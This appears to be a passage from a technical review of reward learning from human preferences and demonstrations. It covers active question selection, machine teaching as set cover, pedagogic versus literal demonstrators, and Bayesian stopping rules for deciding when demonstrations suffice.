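Suppose ten pairs each depend on a separate feature, and nine have a difference of 1 point while one has a difference of 0.1. The objective is about 4,000 if the questions are split equally among the pairs, and about 450 under the ideal split, which puts 90% of the questions on the close pair. For d such pairs, one with a difference of ε, Zhao and Jun prove that a G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their simpler method needs on the order of d + 1/ε², both up to logarithmic factors.

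They also prove a lower bound for every method that is reliable whatever the true weights are. In the example, the bound is about 1,500 answers on average for 95% confidence. It is proportional to the ideal value of the objective, with a constant that depends on the largest reward difference. When that difference is 5 points instead of 1, the constant is about 30 times smaller, so the bound is much weaker.

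The ideal shares depend on the true weights, which the agent doesn't know. Zhao and Jun's first method therefore works in rounds, re-estimating the weights and dropping each pair once it's clear which side the person prefers. At the end it asks all the questions from these rounds again, because the proof requires a final estimate from questions that don't depend on the answers. The second answers must also be independent of the first, and they wouldn't be if the person remembered her first answers. The warm-up phase is a bigger obstacle, because with ten features, 100 pairs and reward differences of at most 1 point, the formula gives about 3 million answers before the first round starts.

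The second method is practical. For each pair, it subtracts the estimated difference from half the width of the uncertainty range, and it always asks about the pair with the largest result. In the example, the result is 3 − 5 = −2 for noise and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for carpet, so the robot asks about carpet.

Zhao and Jun tested this second method on stored human judgements of chatbot answers, in batches of 50, over 50 random splits of the data. It predicted held-out judgements more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice. D-optimal design did well early but stopped improving, while always choosing the closest pair started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models, used as judges, rated the new method's picks above those of all five alternatives, though some differences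 were within the margin of error.

In a synthetic test of the first method, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the closest-pair rule did much worse than the others. The 40 hardest pairs all had nearly the same feature differences, so the rule kept selecting those, and the answers gave little information about the rest. Selecting pairs only by closeness can fail as badly as selecting them only by uncertainty.

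### Comparisons that the agent must stage

A robot that helps a person walk has to run a new control setting, measure its effect on them, and ask whether they prefer it to the previous one, because it can't simply show them two outcomes. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies an agent that learns at the same time which outcomes each setting produces for a user and which outcomes that user wants.

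Their rule looks for settings the user might find about as good as the current one. For each possible question, it simulates the likely outcomes and answers, updates both models, and calculates how much the uncertainty about those comparisons would fall. They compared this rule with choosing questions at random and by expected information gain, using 30 simulated users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes. The table shows how many questions the agent needed to predict preferences with a 10% error rate, and how long they would take at 2 minutes each.

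| How the agent chooses | Questions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 |
| Expected information gain | 563 | 19 |
| Uncertainty near the boundary | 413 | 14 |

The boundary rule saves 57% of the questions, far less than the exponential savings of binary search. The difficulty of the test matters far more than how the agent chooses its questions. On pairs that differed by at least a moderate amount, the boundary rule reached the same error rate after about 50 questions.

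Information gain was sometimes worse than random choice. It needed more questions with the largest number of outcomes tested, and it also did worse on the easiest pairs. Park and Collins suggest that it selects questions on which models disagree about regions with hardly any data, and that there are many such regions in high dimensions. After 1,000 questions, the boundary rule and information gain were about equally good at finding the best setting for a user, but the boundary rule was better when the researchers then restricted the available settings in 210 different ways.

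Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, try to learn how clinicians weigh 13 symptoms and side effects in Parkinson's disease, but only well enough to choose between two kinds of drug. Their method picks the comparison that should reveal most about which drug has the preferable outcome for the patients in question. If neither drug affects tremor, for example, learning how much tremor matters wouldn't change the decision. On partly synthetic data from a group of patients, this method led to better treatment choices than general-purpose rules for picking comparisons did with the same number of comparisons.

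### Random choice and real people

Whether active choice beats random choice also depends on how well the agent estimates its uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained neural networks to predict preferences in 12 control tasks, with 60 simulated answers per task. They combined five ways of estimating the network's uncertainty with three rules for choosing questions. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five. The other two rules were to choose questions on which sampled networks disagree and to choose questions whose answers are hard to predict.

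Better questions didn't always lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik used the actively trained reward models to train policies, all five approaches performed similarly, matching or falling slightly short of policies trained on the true reward.

Most of these reductions come from experiments with simulated people who follow the model that the agent assumes. Zhao and Jun's test used real judgements, but people had made them before the experiment, so nobody had to answer a sequence of unusually difficult questions. Shah and colleagues did give designed questions to online workers, but they had fixed the design in advance. Zhou and Biyik tested their five approaches on answers from many crowd workers and found that none predicted the answers well, which they attribute to differences between the workers.

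## Demonstrations chosen to teach, and knowing when there are enough

In the earlier example of parcels that go up the ramp or in the lift, a robot that only watched needed about 3,000 examples to reach an error rate of 0.1%, and a robot that chose its questions needed 10. The owner already knows her weight limit, so she can teach the robot with two examples, a parcel just light enough for the ramp and one just too heavy. If their weights differ by at most 0.02 kg, any limit that fits both examples misclassifies at most 0.1% of parcels. For greater accuracy, she can choose two parcels that are closer in weight, without adding more examples.

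The teaching dimension of a goal is the smallest number of examples that rules out every other candidate. For a set of candidates, it is the number needed for the goal that is hardest to teach. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, credit the measure to a 1995 paper by Goldman and Kearns. An agent may need 99 questions to find the owner's one exceptional room among 100, but she can teach her goal with one example in that room. If she might also have no exception, the teaching dimension of the set rises from 1 to 100. An owner without an exception has to show every room, because any room she leaves out could be the exception.

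Two parcels can determine a limit to within 0.1%, even though two yes-or-no answers carry at most 2 bits. When the owner teaches, her choice of parcels depends on her goal, so their weights also carry information, and they carry most of it. The counting bound assumed that only her moves depend on her goal.

### Teaching as a covering problem

Demonstrations in one environment can't single out a reward function. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the smallest set of demonstrations that leaves only reward functions under which the teacher's whole policy is optimal. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the teacher never errs. If she takes action a in state s, then for every other action b

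w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where w is the list of weights and μ(s, a) is the list of discounted feature totals from taking a and then following her policy. Each condition cuts away half of the space of weights and leaves the other half, called a half-space.

Their example is a grid with two rows of three cells. The exit is at the top left, the top middle cell is grey and the others are white. The discount factor is 0.9. W is the reward for being in a white cell and G the reward for the grey one. From the top right, the teacher takes the long way round through white cells instead of the short way through the grey one, so

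W·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) ≥ W + 0.9·G + 0.81·W,

which simplifies to G ≤ 2.539·W. She also heads for the exit instead of lingering, so W ≤ 0. Her complete policy implies nothing more than these two conditions.

The task is now a set-cover problem, which means finding the fewest runs that together establish every condition. Brown and Niekum's algorithm works greedily:

1. It calculates the teacher's policy and all the half-spaces that follow from it.
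2. It removes any half-space that the others already imply.
3. It generates a run from each possible starting point and lists the half-spaces that the run establishes.
4. It picks the run that establishes the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeats this until none is left.

| Run starts in | Establishes G ≤ 2.539·W | Establishes W ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | Yes | Yes |
| Top middle | No | Yes |
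| Any bottom cell | No | Yes |

The algorithm picks the run from the top right and stops. A run from the bottom middle shows only that grey is no better than white. More than half of the goals that fit that run would send an agent starting at the top right through the grey cell.

In larger tasks, the greedy algorithm can choose more runs than necessary. Suppose one run establishes conditions 1, 2 and 3, another establishes 4, 5 and 6, and a third establishes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The algorithm takes the third run first and then needs both of the others, although those two would have been enough. With n conditions, the standard guarantee is that the greedy set is at most about 1 + ln n times as large as the smallest set that covers them all. This is weaker than the factor of 1 − 1/e that Brown and Niekum state, which applies instead to covering as many conditions as possible with a fixed number of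 runs.

The tests used 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, and each demonstration was a single move. They compared the algorithm with random moves and with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the remaining weights.

| How the moves were chosen | Moves shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 |
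| Shrinking the volume | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 |

The volume method stops too early when two moves are equally good and the teacher shows both. The remaining weights then lie on a flat sheet, which has zero volume however large it is, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty. It also took nearly three hours per grid, compared with one second for set cover. Teaching with random moves worked better than its error rate suggests, because most of the agent's resulting mistakes barely reduced its reward. Careful teaching matters most when the agent has to learn the whole policy, including what to do in states where a mistake loses little reward.

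In this setting, the teacher always demonstrates the policy that is best for her. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) extends the teaching dimension to noisy examples and to teachers who switch policies to teach different parts of the environment. An owner who switches policies could drive the robot into a side corridor she never uses, just to show it what to do about the trolley there.

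### A lower bound for agents that ask

An agent that asks questions until it is certain of the teacher's policy ends up with answers that rule out every alternative. A teacher who knew the goal could have presented the same answers, so the agent needs at least as many as the smallest teaching set contains. It may need many more, as the exceptional room shows. An agent that guesses before it is certain may finish sooner.

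Brown and Niekum used their greedy set as a benchmark for three ways of choosing questions, on 100 random grids with ten features. Each question named a starting cell, and the teacher answered with a 20-step run. Asking where the teacher's action was hardest to predict ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where the agent's policy might lose the most reward came close to the benchmark, which suggests there was little left to gain on these grids. The benchmark is only an approximate lower bound, because the greedy set may be larger than necessary.

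### Do people teach this way?

Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 online workers to teach a simulated robot to cross a map. Participants clicked on a starting square and the program drew the best route from there, so they couldn't make a mistake in the route itself. In one task, dark ground used ten times as much battery as light ground. The best single demonstration starts where a short dark route and a long light one would use almost the same amount of battery, because taking the long route from there shows how much more battery dark ground uses.

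Of the 40 participants told only to choose informative paths, 5 taught optimally. The other 40 also read that a path is more informative when the alternatives near its start are good options too, and 17 of them taught optimally. This advice reduced the average uncertainty in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Common mistakes were choosing the longest path and starting very close to the goal. Simulated agents needed 8 to 16 times as many random demonstrations as well-chosen ones to perform similarly.

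The program's help hides the fact that people make more errors when options are nearly equal. The best demonstrations often involve such options, like the questions in a binary search. If the penalty is 1 point for a white cell and 2.6 for the grey cell, the two routes from the top right differ by only 0.055 points. With β = 1, a teacher choosing between them would take the better one 51% of the time.

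People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 60 people crossed a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points. Some only had to earn points. The others also knew that a learner would watch them and then act in a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. These teachers visited a wider variety of safe tiles and often walked in loops over them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. They still earned as many points as the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' runs than from the others'.

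Training may help people who don't naturally teach well. *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (2023) used an augmented-reality display to direct 24 novices to demonstrate from the areas where the robot was most uncertain. In tests without the display, their demonstrations had become substantially more efficient on both the original task and a new one.

### When the agent wrongly assumes that it is being taught

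An agent that knows its demonstrations were chosen to teach can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. Brown and Niekum built one that favours reward functions for which the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than an agent that considered only whether the demonstrations were optimal. The demonstrations came from the same algorithm that the agent used to judge them, so its assumption about the teacher was exactly right.

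In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when that assumption is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's owner is as likely to mind the carpet as not, and she demonstrates one trip on which a carpeted and a tiled route are equally long. If she minds, she takes the tiles. If she doesn't mind and is just doing the job, she takes each route half the time. If she doesn't mind and wants to teach the robot this, she always takes the carpet.

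Now she takes the tiles. A robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that she minds the carpet being crossed, while one that assumes she is just doing the job gives this a probability of two thirds. On the next trip, crossing the carpet gains 3 points if she doesn't mind and loses 1 if she does, so the second robot still crosses. The table gives the average gain compared with going round.

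| The owner is actually | Robot assumes she is doing the job | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1 | 1.5 |
| Doing the job | 1 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof compares neighbouring cases:

1. With a teacher, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that doesn't, because its behaviour is the best response to a teacher.
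2. With a robot that doesn't expect teaching, a teacher does at least as well as someone just doing the job, because her teaching is meant to improve on that behaviour for this very robot.
3. With someone just doing the job, a robot that expects this does at least as well as one that expects teaching.

Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is therefore at least as harmful as the opposite mistake. But which assumption is better on average also depends on how often the robot's owner teaches, and if the owner nearly always does, the robot gains from assuming so.

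They then tested both assumptions on the runs that Ho and colleagues had recorded. A robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was the true one. When people were just doing the task, the robot did clearly worse if it expected teaching. Even when people were trying to teach, expecting teaching didn't help, and the robot did slightly worse in this sample. One reason is that only 70% of these teachers fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations with that mixture, accuracy fell to 90% for a robot that expected teaching but hardly changed for one that didn't. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also depart from the model in other ways. A mixed model predicted the teachers' moves far better but didn't improve the robot's inferences about their rewards.

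### How many demonstrations are enough?

Abbeel and Ng's formula fixes the number of demonstrations in advance and has to allow for the least convenient goal. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate how badly the agent's current policy might do, given the demonstrations it has actually seen:

1. The agent draws a sample of, say, 1,000 reward functions, each with a probability that reflects how well it explains the demonstrations under the logistic rule.
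2. For each one, it calculates how far its own policy would fall short of the best policy.
3. It sorts the 1,000 shortfalls and takes the 961st smallest as its bound. The 950th would be the 95th percentile of the sample, and the other 11 places allow for sampling error.

They tested this on 200 random 9-by-9 grids, with eight features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 100-step demonstrations. The last column gives the number of demonstrations Abbeel and Ng's formula requires for a guarantee of the same size with 95% confidence.

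| Demonstrations seen | Bayesian bound on the shortfall | Demonstrations by Abbeel and Ng's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 10,500 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 144,000 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 523,000 |

Brown and Niekum make their own comparison with a later bound by Syed and Schapire. They give 23,146 demonstrations for the first row, about twice what the formula in their appendix yields.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for every list of weights and requires no model of the demonstrator's errors, whereas the Bayesian bound depends on a prior and on the logistic rule. Even if the prior and the rule are both right, there is a 5% chance that the true shortfall exceeds the bound. In the experiment, the true weights were drawn from the agent's prior, and the demonstrator never erred. Under these favourable conditions, the bound was at least as large as the true shortfall in 98% of the tests.

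Considering only plausible goals also helped in a driving simulator. The agent saw one demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random and never hit anything. It then ranked three policies, including one that drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane and one that aimed at other cars. A worst-case comparison of feature totals ranked the safe policy last, because its use of the lanes differed most from the demonstration. The Bayesian bound ranked the safe policy first and the one that aimed at other cars last.

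Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this bound into a stopping rule. Since the scale of a reward function is arbitrary, they divide the shortfall by the difference in expected reward between the best policy and random behaviour. A value of 0.1 means the agent's policy falls short of the best one by a tenth of that difference. The agent recalculates the bound after each demonstration and stops asking for more once the bound is below the user's threshold.

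On a 5-by-5 grid, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each a single move. Trinh and colleagues contrast their method with Abbeel and Ng's formula, which gives 1,624,056 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the formula's 0.1 is measured in units of reward rather than as a share of the gap between the best policy and random behaviour.

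They also compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first, stopping when the policy no longer changes, often ended the lesson too early, since several similar demonstrations can leave a wrong policy unchanged. Chakraborty and Ma use an extreme case in one of their proofs, where every demonstration may happen to come from the same uninformative situation. The second, stopping when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations held back from training, was about as accurate as the Bayesian rule but required more demonstrations.

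Eleven people then taught the agent in a grid and a driving task, without knowing which rule was in use.

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid | States demonstrated, driving | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bound | 22% | 25% | 4.3 and 4.2 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 69% | 3.5 and 3.0 |
| Held-back demonstrations | 64% | 60% | 4.0 and 4.0 |

The differences in ratings were not statistically significant. With the Bayesian rule, people needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than simulated demonstrators who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect participants chose informative states, which would fit the evidence that people adapt their behaviour when they teach.

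A much simpler check needs no model of the person. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies it to conversations handled by AI agents, but it also works for demonstrations. If a fraction p of runs reach a state the robot hasn't seen, the chance that n runs in a row contain no such state is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After 150 runs without a new state, the robot can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its owner's future runs will contain one. The check doesn't explain why she acts as she does, and the count has to start again if the mix of tasks changes.

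### What a stopping test can miss

Checking after every demonstration gives an agent many chances to stop by mistake. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), a paper on sensing, points out that a rule which stops as soon as a probability exceeds 95% does not limit the overall rate of false stops to 5%. If the prior and the model of the person are right, at least 95% of stops are still justified on average across owners, but the rate for a particular owner may be much lower. If 96% of owners don't mind the carpet, a robot that requires 95% confidence stops before the first demonstration and is wrong about the other 4%.

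The test can also fail for typical owners if the robot's model of the person is wrong. A robot that expects only random mistakes soon becomes confident that a habitual mistake is a preference, and it stops. Brown and Niekum found a milder form of this problem when their demonstrator moved at random 20% of the time. If the agent assumed nearly perfect behaviour, its bound on the shortfall was often too low. Trinh and colleagues report that false stops in their test stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. They suggest estimating a person's error rate in a calibration session before the lesson.

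A missing feature is harder to notice. If no feature records the noise that the owner hates, the calculated shortfalls leave out the harm from a noisy trip, and more demonstrations can lower the bound without making the robot quieter. The robot may explain her detours around a meeting room as a liking for the tiles on the longer route, then drive over tiles past a meeting somewhere else. Trinh and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features, and their test cannot check this.

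Demonstrations held back from training can expose some of these errors. If the robot expects to mispredict its owner's choice at 8% of junctions but does so at 30%, its model is wrong somewhere. This check misses any habit that she follows on every trip, because the robot predicts it perfectly.
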